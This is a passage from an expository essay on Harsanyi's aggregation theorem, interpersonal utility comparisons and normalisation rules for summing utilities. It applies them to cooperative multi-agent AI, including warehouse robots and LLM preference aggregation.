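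Philosophers disagree about how the theorem relates to comparisons of utility between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that John Broome thought the theorem presupposed them, while Richard Jeffrey thought they could be derived from a social ranking already judged to be fair. Harsanyi held that anyone who satisfies the premises must act as if they were making such comparisons, just as a rational bettor must act as if they assigned probabilities. Neither Jeffrey's view nor Harsanyi's is much help in deciding which joint policy is more cooperative, because on both views the comparisons come from a ranking that the person deciding doesn't have yet.

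### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had sketched a different argument in 1953, which he did not state as a theorem until 1977. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set it out formally. An observer has to judge social states while having an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's preferences. The observer satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when choosing between lotteries over pairs, where a pair consists of a social state and the person one would be in it. When two states are compared from the position of the same person, the observer agrees with that person (the acceptance principle). A social state x then has the value

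W(x) = (1/n)[U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + Uₙ(x)],

where each Uᵢ is a utility function for person i.

The equal chances make the weights equal, at 1/n, which the aggregation theorem does not do. But the units of the Uᵢ come from the observer's own preferences between being one person and being another. One observer might think that getting a banana instead of a coconut matters twice as much for Ann as for Bob. If Ann and Bob each have utility 0 for a coconut and 1 for a banana, this observer ranks outcomes by 2u_A + u_B, despite having an equal chance of being either. Another observer might rank them by u_A + 2u_B. The acceptance principle allows both rankings because it covers only comparisons made from one person's position.

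Harsanyi relied on empathy to make comparisons between people. Mongin and Pivato doubt that empathy can go far enough, because an observer can take on some of the preferences of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all. They add that if observers ignore all of their own preferences, it is unclear who is judging. John Rawls rejected both the equal probabilities and the use of expected utility, and argued that people who did not know their place in society would choose by maximin. Using each observer's subjective probabilities instead of equal ones creates another difficulty, because each set of probabilities an observer might hold gives a different welfare function.

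### Utility and welfare

Sen's main objection to Harsanyi is that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents choices between gambles, and its differences need not also measure amounts of welfare. This objection would stand even if everyone's units were comparable.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a case in which each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other 0, the utilities add up to about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but the equal distribution has the higher sum of utilities. A society that ranks distributions by this sum satisfies Harsanyi's premises and is prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The theorem therefore implies that if it is good for individuals to be cautious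 in gambles over well-being, society must favour equality of well-being. A utilitarian has to argue that individuals should be neutral towards such gambles.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, separates this objection from the one about weights. She writes that even if each person's utility correctly measures their own welfare, the result is weighted utilitarianism, in which one person's welfare may count for more than another's. She accepts the objection about weights and defends Harsanyi only against the claim that utility and welfare might differ in shape. In her view, words like "well-being" did not refer to one definite quantity before decision theory existed. Asking whether one of a person's gains was twice as large as another was like asking whether one box is twice the size of another without saying whether "size" means length or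 volume. She concludes that Harsanyi was free to use gambles to settle the meaning, so he can't be accused of measuring the wrong thing.

Harsanyi replied to Sen that people who accept his axioms already choose policies by a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and that refusing to call these utilities welfare only hides the fact. The economist John Weymark, who had formalized Sen's objection, returned to it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). He conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had, in reply, identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it rescued Harsanyi's conclusion.

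Luce and Raiffa made a similar criticism in 1957, warning against treating utilities derived from gambles as measures of how strongly people prefer things. Hosoya restates this criticism as a theorem. He considers a second kind of utility function, due to Franz Alt, whose differences represent how large an improvement is for a person. In 1999 Charles Harvey proved a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for Alt's utilities, assuming that society regards two improvements as equal if every individual does. Hosoya shows that if the premises of both theorems hold, along with some technical conditions, each person's two utility functions must be the same up to a positive affine transformation.

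His example shows why. Suppose Ann has x units of money, her utility for gambles is √x, and her Alt utility is x. Some fixed improvement for Bob adds 1 to his utility for gambles. If the weights are equal, Harsanyi's sum makes this improvement as valuable as moving Ann from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4, or from 4 to 9, since each move adds 1 to √x. On the Alt scale, these moves are worth 1, 3 and 5. If both sums ranked outcomes the same way, Bob's one improvement would have to be worth three different amounts on that scale.

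One could welcome this result because economists have methods for estimating utility from gambles but not for estimating Alt's utility. Hosoya, however, suspects that Pareto indifference is too strong a premise. It makes society exactly as averse to risk as Ann is when a gamble affects only her money, but he thinks people should be more careful when they act for others. He concludes that anyone who shares Luce and Raiffa's view must reject Pareto indifference. One could also doubt that society has a measure of the size of improvements, which Harvey's theorem requires but Harsanyi's does not.

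The debate matters less for summed rewards than the problem of weights does. A robot's return is a utility function by construction, and an evaluator can add up returns without calling them welfare, but the evaluator still has to choose how to weight them.

### Diamond's objection

In 1967 Peter Diamond argued that society should not have to satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose Ann and Bob both want a single indivisible good, and society is indifferent about which of them gets it. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. Yet many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

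Harsanyi answered in 1975 that people acting for others should follow, if anything, "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Hosoya recounts that Sen did not believe such standards included independence. A better argument for Harsanyi's side concerns what happens after the toss. If the coin selects Ann, a society that strictly prefers tossing to giving her the good has the same reason to toss again, and so on without end. Diamond's supporters can answer that Bob has now had his chance, so giving Ann the good after a toss differs from giving it to her without one. But then the description of an outcome has to include how it came about, which a table of final returns omits.

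Other egalitarians object to the Pareto premise. In one of the proof's two coin tosses, Ann and Bob either both get the fruit they want or both get coconuts, so neither ends up better off than the other. Someone who cares about equality of results may prefer this toss, even though Ann and Bob are indifferent between the two.

### When people hold different beliefs

In Harsanyi's setting, everyone agrees on the probabilities. Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory lets probabilities differ between people, and derives each person's probabilities and utilities from their preferences. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the aggregation theorem then fails. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) summarises the result as follows. If individuals and society all maximise expected utility in Savage's sense and the Pareto principle holds, society must adopt one individual's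 preferences, unless everyone has the same beliefs or everyone has the same utility function.

One of Brandl's examples shows how the Pareto principle causes trouble. A risky option yields outcome a in state 1 and outcome b in state 2, while a safe option yields outcome c in both.

| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Expected utility of risky option | Expected utility of safe option |
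|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 2 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Agent 1 is indifferent and agent 2 prefers the risky option, so the strong Pareto principle favours it. But each agent likes it only because each expects to be the one who benefits. The risky option gives a total utility of 1 in every state, while the safe one gives 1.7, so a planner who adds up utilities prefers the safe option whatever probabilities the planner assigns to the states. Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity and argued that society need not respect it.

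Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler avoided the impossibility in 2004 by restricting the Pareto principle to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. Society's probabilities are then a weighted combination of individual probabilities. Its utility is again a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, so the problem of choosing weights returns. Mongin and Pivato describe more drastic alternatives. Society can respect all unanimous preferences between prospects and give up maximising expected utility, or it can maximise expected utility and respect unanimity only about final outcomes.

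An evaluator avoids this difficulty by averaging the agents' returns over the same simulated episodes, because this applies the same probabilities to every agent. An evaluator who instead adds up the agents' own predictions of their returns can still face it, since the agents may have learned different models of the environment.

### How AI researchers use the theorem

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to a hypothetical "friendly AI" that acts on behalf of a population. It concludes that the AI maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities "for some set of scalars", which is the strongest conclusion the theorem supports.

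The thesis *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* cites Harsanyi's theorem as a theoretical justification for a more specific formula, in which player 1 maximises V₁ + αV₂. Here V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected returns, and α is player 1's degree of cooperation, from 0 for ignoring player 2 to 1 for cooperating fully. The thesis rightly adds that the players must share the same beliefs about what each policy leads to. But it describes the theorem as showing that Pareto efficient policies maximise a fixed weighted sum, and then sets both weights to 1 without comparing the players' units, assuming instead that the players already agree on which welfare function is fair. If someone doubled the numbers in player 2's reward function, a fully cooperative agent that behaved exactly as before would have α = ½ and count as half cooperative.

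Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, want to train language models on the average utility of users who disagree. They justify this target with a version of Harsanyi's theorem that also requires society to "treat users symmetrically", and conclude that social welfare is the unweighted sum of users' utilities. Equal weights do need this extra premise, but treating users symmetrically requires knowing which gain to one user matches which gain to another. Aouad et al. also acknowledge that their utilities are for guaranteed outcomes, while Harsanyi's are for lotteries.

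Their statistical model assumes a common unit of utility without justification. In the model, each user adds random noise to the utilities of two responses and picks the higher total, and the noise has the same spread for everyone. A utility difference of 1 therefore means that a user picks the higher-utility response about 73% of the time. Users who choose more consistently get larger utility differences and more influence on the average. This is reasonable if they are consistent because they care more, but they might just read more carefully.

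The difference can change which response wins. In an example adapted from the paper, 70% of users value a response at 1, the other 30% value it at −6, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The response averages −1.1, so it loses. If the 30% have only a third as much at stake as their consistency suggests, their value should be −2, and the response wins with an average of 0.1.

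## What could make one agent's gain comparable with another's

Harsanyi's premises allow any positive weights, so choosing the weights requires some further fact or judgement about how one agent's gain compares with another's. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Binmore (2009) separates the question of what economists mean by a unit of utility from the question of how to compare one person's units with another's. Many people think that such comparisons make no sense, but Binmore believes that rational ethics would then have little or no content. Others have proposed grounds for comparison, from moral judgement to the limits of perception.

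### Value judgements

Lionel Robbins, who helped turn economists against adding utilities in the 1930s, did not want to ban comparisons. According to Pivato (2010), *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, he considered them "purely normative" but still gave normative analysis an important role in economics. An economist could assume, for example, that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction in similar circumstances. According to the Mises Institute's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, a critical account, Robbins granted that economics cannot establish this assumption. The account adds that it is hard to say what "equal capacity for satisfaction" means.

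On Robbins's view, a warehouse manager who counts a clean bay as worth two pallets is making a value judgement. Watching the robots could not prove the manager wrong, and another manager could reasonably choose different weights. This view makes it clear that the manager is responsible for the weights, but it doesn't help anyone choose them.

### Imagining oneself in another's position

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, treats comparisons as factual judgements that can be mistaken, such as which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He assumes that people's utility functions differ because of their genes, education and experience. If Rᵢ lists these characteristics for person i, and Aᵢ lists the resources available to that person, then i's utility is V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ), where V represents psychological laws that are the same for everyone. We know little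 about V, so we often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. Harsanyi replies to Robbins that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He allows that some comparisons may be impossible, such as those that depend on how much admirers of esoteric abstract art really enjoy it.

Harsanyi and Binmore both appeal to empathetic preferences, such as those of Harsanyi's impartial observer between being one person and being another. Suppose an observer considers two coin tosses. In the first, she becomes Ann with a banana or Bob with a coconut. In the second, she becomes Ann with a coconut or Bob with a banana. If she is indifferent and maximises expected utility, then

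½V(Ann, banana) + ½V(Bob, coconut) = ½V(Ann, coconut) + ½V(Bob, banana).

Rearranging shows that she thinks Ann and Bob would gain equally from getting a banana instead of a coconut. She doesn't have to decide which of them is better off.

Observers may disagree about how one person's gain compares with another's. *Objective Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1995) examines how to merge conflicting comparisons into a single set. Under mild conditions, if the comparisons cover only levels and differences of utility, the only method is to adopt one person's comparisons and ignore everyone else's. Other methods are possible if ratios of utility are also comparable between people, which requires a natural zero of utility.

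Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, doubts that comparisons can be based on empathetic preferences. An observer might prefer to be Ann because Ann is nobler, which doesn't show that Ann is better off. If the observer prefers to be Ann because Ann seems better off, the preference depends on a comparison the observer has already made. Hausman thinks psychological laws don't solve this problem because they explain how people acquire preferences, not how to compare the satisfaction of different people's preferences. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, also concludes that comparisons are impossible if preferences are the only source of information about well-being, and he takes this as a reason to reject that restriction.

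### Positions in a preference ranking

Hausman mainly asks what we could compare if well-being were only the satisfaction of preferences. Utility would then only record an outcome's place in a person's ranking. We might count the alternatives ranked above and below it, but the count depends on how we divide up the alternatives, and there are infinitely many if we include lotteries.

If utilities come from preferences over lotteries and have upper and lower bounds, Hausman thinks the only correct way to compare them is to set the bottom of each person's scale to 0 and the top to 1. Others had defended this zero–one rule as fair, but Hausman argues that two people at the bottom of their rankings have no preferences satisfied, so neither can be less satisfied than the other. The endpoints are the best and worst of everything the person has conceived of, not of the options currently available.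 People who are good at imagining bliss therefore count as worse off than others in the same circumstances. Hausman thinks such results count against identifying well-being with preference satisfaction, not against the rule as a way of comparing preferences. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a 1996 reply with the same main title, Weintraub contends that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. She adds that if a theory of well-being had to permit ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories would have difficulty meeting that requirement too.

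Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a utility measure for two agents who face infinitely many options. Each agent's utility from a policy is the share of all policies that the agent likes no better than that one. In their example, the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus must choose a policy x between 0 and 1. Caesar prefers low values and Bibulus prefers high ones, so their utilities are 1 − x and x. Echenique and Núñez select the policy that maximizes the smaller utility, which is x = 0.5. Adding the utilities would not help the consuls choose, because the total is 1 for every policy.

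They also describe a bargaining procedure, the multimatum, which leads to this compromise even if the person who sets it up doesn't know the agents' preferences. One agent offers a set of policies. The other either picks a policy from that set or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first agent must choose.

Hausman's objection to counting applies here, because the shares depend on how we measure the set of policies. Suppose x is the side length of a square park. If we measure the policies by side length, the compromise is a side of 0.5, but if we measure them by area, it is an area of 0.5, which means a side of about 0.71. Echenique and Núñez write that they "have not solved the ethical dilemmas" of comparison. They prove that any Pareto efficient policy at which neither agent gets its favourite outcome is a compromise under some measure. Choosing the measure therefore has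 much the same effect as choosing the weights in a sum.

### Just-noticeable differences

In 1881, Francis Edgeworth suggested that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive should count equally for everyone. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) develops this idea using only people's choices. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest increase that a person detects with a given probability, usually 75%. In Duncan Luce's example, a coffee drinker can't tell n grains of sugar from n + 1, but can tell an unsweetened cup from a sweet one. Luce represented such a person by a utility function u and a threshold δ, so that the person strictly prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) > δ. Multiplying u by 10 also multiplies δ by 10, so the number of thresholds between two outcomes stays the same, and we can measure each person's gains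 by counting thresholds.

Argenziano and Gilboa assume that society has a threshold δ₀ of its own. Their main axiom, Consistency, applies when only one person's goods change. Society then strictly prefers the change if that person does, and not otherwise. They prove that social utility has the form

u₀ = c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁ + (δ₀/δ₂)u₂ + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ

for outcomes that are a whole number of thresholds apart for everyone. A gain that only just exceeds one person's threshold must also only just exceed society's, so one noticeable step has the same value whoever takes it. If society only had to agree with each person's strict preferences, and could also react to gains that the person doesn't notice, it could give some people extra weight.

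This rule often agrees with common moral views. For example, it gives the nearer parking space to a disabled driver who may notice every extra 100 metres to the door, rather than to a driver who may not. But it also gives the better bottle of wine to a connoisseur rather than to someone who can barely tell the bottles apart. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the second person might learn to appreciate wine, so a total over several periods can favour sharing the good bottles. Their reply doesn't help people who will never notice the difference. A trained taster may also notice a difference without caring much about it.

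Aouad and colleagues' method for averaging users' utilities, described in the previous section, assumes that every user's choices are equally noisy, so it in effect counts just-noticeable differences.

### A unit outside the agents

Luce and Raiffa saw no "outside thing" that could give two people's utilities a common unit. Caradonna and Raines propose one, which they call a virtual commodity. It is a family of transformations φₜ, where φₜ(x) is the outcome x with t more units of the commodity. Adding zero units leaves x unchanged, and adding t₁ units and then t₂ units gives the same result as adding t₁ + t₂ at once. The commodity can be a physical good such as rice. It can also be a proportional increase in every quantity in x, φₜ(x) = eᵗx, where adding one unit multiplies each quantity by about 2.7.

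A virtual commodity is a unit for the utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome x and every feasible t. For example, ln x is measured in units of proportional increase, because ln(eᵗx) = ln x + t. The function √x is not, because the same proportional increase adds more to √x when x is large. Caradonna and Raines prove that every sufficiently smooth utility function has a unit of this kind, and that a unit determines the utility function up to an added constant. They call several agents' utilities interpersonally comparable if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them.

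They also provide a test. The gradient of a utility function at an outcome lists how fast utility rises as each component of the outcome increases. Agents who share a unit need a small change, at every outcome, that raises all their utilities at a rate of exactly 1. Such a change exists if and only if we cannot make the zero vector by multiplying the gradients by numbers that add up to 1 (some may be negative) and adding the results. The utilities pass the test if this holds at every outcome, provided that the number of independent gradients is the same everywhere. With two agents and two components, the test works like this:

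- Gradients of (1, 2) and (2, 4) fail, because 2·(1, 2) − 1·(2, 4) = (0, 0). The agents want the same changes, but the second agent's utility always rises twice as fast.
- Gradients of (1, 2) and (−1, −2) fail, because half of each adds up to (0, 0). Nothing benefits both agents, so the players of a zero-sum game never share a unit.
- Gradients of (1, 2) and (3, 1) pass. The change (0.2, 0.4) raises both utilities at a rate of 1.

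If we triple the second agent's utility in the last example, the gradients become (1, 2) and (9, 3), which also pass the test. The test can detect a change in one agent's scale only if the agents' gradients are linearly dependent, as they always are when there are more agents than components. So it can't show that the scales of two agents with different preferences are right.

Caradonna and Raines then prove that a planner must rank outcomes by the plain sum of comparable utilities if the planner satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions, treats all agents alike, and compares gains but not levels. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved a similar theorem in 1977, but they assumed that gains were comparable. Caradonna and Raines justify this assumption by requiring a shared unit.

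But the same agents can have several shared units, which can give different sums. In the warehouse, we can take lotteries over the three joint policies and use a shift of probability as the virtual commodity. Moving all the probability from mutual blocking to forklift-first raises the forklift's expected return by 6 and the sweeper's by 1. With this unit, we have to divide the forklift's returns by 6 and the sweeper's by 1 before adding them. Moving the probability to sweeper-first instead raises the forklift's expected return by 1 and the sweeper's by 5, so we would have to divide by 1 and 5.

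| Shift that serves as the unit | Total under forklift-first | Total under sweeper-first |
|---|---|---|
| From blocking to forklift-first | 8/6 + 2/1 ≈ 3.3 | 3/6 + 6/1 = 6.5 |
| From blocking to sweeper-first | 8/1 + 2/5 = 8.4 | 3/1 + 6/5 = 4.2 |

Both units satisfy the definition, but the first favours giving priority to the sweeper and the second favours giving it to the forklift. For any positive exchange rate between the two robots' points, some shift of probability makes that rate the right one. The theory therefore rules out none of the weights that Harsanyi's theorem allows in this case.

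This condition is more restrictive when there are many agents with varied preferences, because one shift has to benefit all of them. If their preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the planner can then add suitably weighted utilities, multiply gains over the worst outcome, or use a rule from a family between these two. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that choosing the unit requires further economic or moral considerations. They claim only that a planner can consistently treat comparable utilities as having a common unit, not that these utilities measure what people feel.

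### Approximate comparisons

Even if we can't agree on one exchange rate, we may be able to rule out extreme ones. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. If Nero gained 1 unit and a million others lost 1 each, the fire would raise the total only if Nero's unit were worth more than a million times as much as the average unit lost. Sen proposed using a range of weights and ranking one outcome above another only if it has the larger weighted sum for every weight in the range. This leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, but fewer than the Pareto criterion does. The robustness test for totals in section 2 uses the same idea.

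Pivato grounds this idea in judgements about people's lives. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his family are in a concentration camp, almost anyone would agree that Zara is better off. If their circumstances are similar, there may be no answer to who is better off. He therefore ranks combinations of a psychological state and a physical state, but allows some combinations to remain unranked against each other. The ranking must agree with each person's own ranking of physical states. Combinations might be unranked because we don't know the true comparison or because there isn't one.

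Pivato also argues that we make such comparisons about ourselves. Someone considering psychotherapy, for example, has to compare possible future selves who have different personalities and desires. He finds it plausible that if people can do this, they can also make at least some comparisons with others.

*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) shows how partial comparisons lead to a partial ranking by sums. One prospect for society is better than another if it gives a higher average expected utility on every utility scale that agrees with the comparisons we accept. This rule could settle whether to transfer wealth from the very rich to the very poor, but it would often leave close cases open. It also needs some clear comparisons to start from, and there are no obvious ones between two robots in a warehouse.

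### Which comparisons support which rule

Social choice theorists have worked out which rules each kind of comparison permits. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* adapts the results of d'Aspremont and Gevers, Roberts and others for engineers, who usually minimise costs. The table below gives these results for utilities. Unless noted otherwise, each rule must respect unanimous preferences and rank any two outcomes using only the utilities of those two.

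| What is comparable between agents | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rule | Possible ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | The same increasing transformation for all | Maximin, with a mild equity condition | Shares of policies that each agent ranks no higher |
| Nothing | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | None, or the product of gains over a fixed benchmark if rankings may also depend on the benchmark | None needed |
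| Gains | a·uᵢ + bᵢ | Weighted sum, or the plain sum if agents are treated alike | Just-noticeable differences, or a shared virtual commodity |
| Levels and gains | a·uᵢ + b | The average plus a term that depends on each agent's distance from it | Harsanyi's psychological laws, or the zero–one rule |

The last row includes the plain sum, maximin, and compromises between them. The first row applies only when utilities represent just a ranking. Harsanyi points out that anyone who accepts utilities based on lotteries and can compare levels must also be able to compare gains, because matching two levels fixes the unit.

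*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* illustrates the choice of comparability assumption with 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters who share the last part of their route. If only gains are comparable, the planner minimises total delay, regardless of who gets the faster road. If levels are comparable too, perhaps because everyone has 24 hours in a day, the planner can give the faster road to the long-distance commuters, who have already lost time. If nothing is comparable, the planner can maximise the product of the commuters' time savings relative to uncontrolled traffic. According to the paper, the choice of assumption can itself be a decision about fairness.

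### What the grounds mean for artificial agents

Most of these proposals are about people. If an agent's reward is only a training signal, Harsanyi's method would need psychological laws connecting the agent's design to its well-being, and nobody has such laws for a robot forklift. Hausman's rule needs only a bounded utility function, so we could apply it to a robot's reward function. But the rule compares how well preferences are satisfied, and doing so doesn't show that the robot has preferences that matter morally. A commenter on a summary of Hausman's article objected that the rule would make a bacterium's whole range of outcomes count as much as a human's.

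Just-noticeable differences would often depend on a setting that the designer controls. Many learning agents choose between options partly at random. Under a common rule called softmax, the odds of choosing the better of two options are e^(d/τ), where d is the difference in expected return and τ is a setting called the temperature. A 75% chance of choosing the better option means odds of 3 to 1, so the just-noticeable difference is τ·ln 3, or about 1.1τ points. Halving the sweeper's temperature would double the weight of its points without changing its reward function. An agent that always chose the better option would have a just-noticeable difference of zero, which can't be used as a unit.

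A value judgement doesn't require any facts about what the robots experience. If the warehouse's owner sets the exchange rate between pallets and bays, the total measures how useful the robots' joint behaviour is to the owner. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it isn't the sum of the two robots' welfare.

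## Putting utilities on a common scale by normalising them

Normalisation sets each agent's unit from features of that agent's own utility function, so it does not require a value judgement about pallets and bays or facts about what the agents feel. The best-known rule, the zero–one rule that Hausman discussed, gives every agent's utilities the same range. Other rules equalise the variance of the agents' utilities, or the distance from the mean to one of the extremes. All these rules cancel arbitrary changes of reward scale, but they can favour different outcomes, and their results depend on which outcomes are included in the calculation.

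### Four formulas and an example

Take a list of outcomes and agent i's utility for each. Let maxᵢ, minᵢ and μᵢ be the largest, smallest and average of these utilities. Their variance σᵢ² is the average squared distance from μᵢ, and its square root σᵢ is the standard deviation. Each rule divides the agent's utilities by a measure of spread, sᵢ:

- Range normalisation uses sᵢ = maxᵢ − minᵢ.
- Max-mean normalisation uses sᵢ = maxᵢ − μᵢ.
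- Mean-min normalisation uses sᵢ = μᵢ − minᵢ.
- Variance normalisation uses sᵢ = σᵢ, which gives every agent a variance of 1.

The total for an outcome x is then u₁(x)/s₁ + … + uₙ(x)/sₙ. Range normalisation usually subtracts minᵢ first, so that each scale runs from 0 to 1, but this shifts every total by the same constant and doesn't change how outcomes rank. If a designer multiplies one agent's rewards by 10, uᵢ and sᵢ both grow tenfold, so the total stays the same.

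With two agents, each rule sets an exchange rate at which one of agent 2's points is worth s₁/s₂ of agent 1's points. Suppose there are five outcomes, with agent 1's utility first: P(1, 0), Q(0.1, 1), R(0, 1), S(0, 0) and T(0, 1). Q dominates R, S and T, so only P or Q can have the largest total. Agent 1 gets 0.9 more from P than from Q, and agent 2 gets 1 less, so P has the largest total when one of agent 2's points is worth less than 0.9 of agent 1's.

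| Rule | s₁ | s₂ | Value of agent 2's point in agent 1's points | Total for P | Total for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Max-mean | 0.78 | 0.4 | 1.95 | 1.28 | 2.63 |
| Mean-min | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 4.55 | 2.12 |
| Variance | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.8 | 2.55 | 2.30 |

Two of the rules favour Q and two favour P, although they all use the same utilities.

Changing the list can also change the winner. If we delete R and T, which nobody has a reason to choose over Q, the standard deviations become 0.45 and 0.47. Q then wins under variance normalisation, by about 2.34 to 2.22. Range normalisation is unaffected, because each agent's best and worst utilities are still on the list.

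Range normalisation is sensitive to a different change, the addition of a bad outcome. Suppose we add V(0, −1) to the original five outcomes. V is worse for agent 2 than the other five and no better for agent 1. Adding it doubles agent 2's range, so each of agent 2's points now counts for half as much, and P wins by 1.5 to 1.1.

### Axioms for relative utilitarianism

Summing utilities after range normalisation is called relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Arrow required society to rank two options using only how people rank those two. They argue that this is impossible if comparisons between people are to rest on preferences, because we can learn that someone strongly prefers x to y only by seeing how that person compares both with other options. Their main change is to let social preferences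 respond to the strength of people's preferences. They prove that, for preferences over lotteries, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the resulting axioms.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, split Arrow's restriction into two parts, both concerning the menu of currently available options. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the ranking of the menu may not depend on preferences over anything outside it. Under menu independence, removing an option may not change the ranking of the rest. Peitler and Schlag also require the planner to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, respect the strong Pareto principle and ignore people's identities. No rule satisfies all five requirements, so they weaken the first two, one at a time.

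Both weakened versions use comparability. An option is comparable to a set of others if, for each person, some lottery over the set is as good as that option. The lottery can differ from person to person. Each person's utility for the option therefore lies within the range of their utilities for the set.

- If removing an option has to leave the ranking unchanged only when the option is comparable to the rest of the menu, the planner must add up utilities that run from 0 to 1 over the menu.
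- If the planner has to ignore preferences over an outside option only when that option is comparable to the others, the planner must add up utilities that run from 0 to 1 over all possible options, available or not.

The proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the planner maximises a weighted sum of utilities, so only the weights remain to be determined. To find them, Peitler and Schlag consider outcomes that are best for one person and worst for everyone else. Suppose there is one such outcome for Ann and another for Bob. Swapping Ann's and Bob's preferences swaps the roles of the two outcomes, so an impartial planner must be indifferent between them. When each person's utility is scaled from 0 to 1, the weighted sum equals Ann's weight for the first outcome and Bob's weight for the second, so the two weights are equal. Adding such outcomes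 to a menu doesn't extend anyone's utility range, so by the weakened axiom it doesn't change how the planner ranks the existing options.

The five-outcome example shows why these axioms lead to normalising by range rather than variance. R is as good as S for agent 1 and as good as Q for agent 2, so it is comparable to the rest of the menu, and so is T. Deleting R and T must therefore not affect the choice between P and Q, but with variance normalisation it does. V is not comparable, because it is worse for agent 2 than every lottery over the other outcomes, so the axioms allow its presence to affect the choice.

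An example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce shows how much the result can depend on whether utilities are normalised over the menu or over all possible options. Under option x, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only these two options set the scale, each child's worse option scores 0 and better option scores 1, so x totals 4 and y totals 1. If the scale also includes possible outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to each child's score, and y has a much higher total than x. Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu rule for bargaining, where they think a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve, and the wider rule for public policy.

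### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for equalising variance instead. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh what is at stake according to each, which has the same mathematical form as comparing utilities between people. They aim to give equal say, meaning equal influence over decisions, to theories the person finds equally credible, or to people who count equally.

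They first reject max-mean and mean-min normalisation, because these can give unequal influence to two agents who want exactly opposite things. Suppose one agent's utilities for four outcomes are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the other's are −1, −1, −1 and 0. The first agent's maximum is 0.25 above its mean, and the second's is 0.75 above. Max-mean normalisation therefore gives the first agent three times the weight of the second, so the first always gets its way. Range and variance normalisation give the two equal weight.

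They object that range normalisation ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose there are 100 outcomes. One agent values half of them at 1 and half at 0. Another values 98 of them at 0.5, one at 1 and one at 0. Both ranges are 1, but when the second agent prefers one outcome to another, the difference is usually 0.5, while for the first agent it is always 1. The standard deviations are 0.5 for the first agent and about 0.07 for the second, so variance normalisation gives each unit of the second agent's utility about seven times as much weight as a unit of the first's.

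Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with Sophie, who is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad on the second theory as the whole distance between the two extremes on the first. Saving a family covers only a tiny part of that distance, so Sophie must tell the truth.

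They also give two formal arguments for normalising by variance. In the first, a utility function over n outcomes is a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate per outcome. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has equal coordinates and no influence, so they measure an agent's influence by the distance from its point to the line of such points. The nearest point on the line has every coordinate equal to the agent's mean utility, and the distance to it is √n times the standard deviation of the agent's utilities. Agents therefore have equal influence when their utilities have equal variance.

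This argument assumes ordinary straight-line distance. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation. If we add up the differences in all the coordinates, it supports equalising each agent's average distance from its median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance is not obviously correct.

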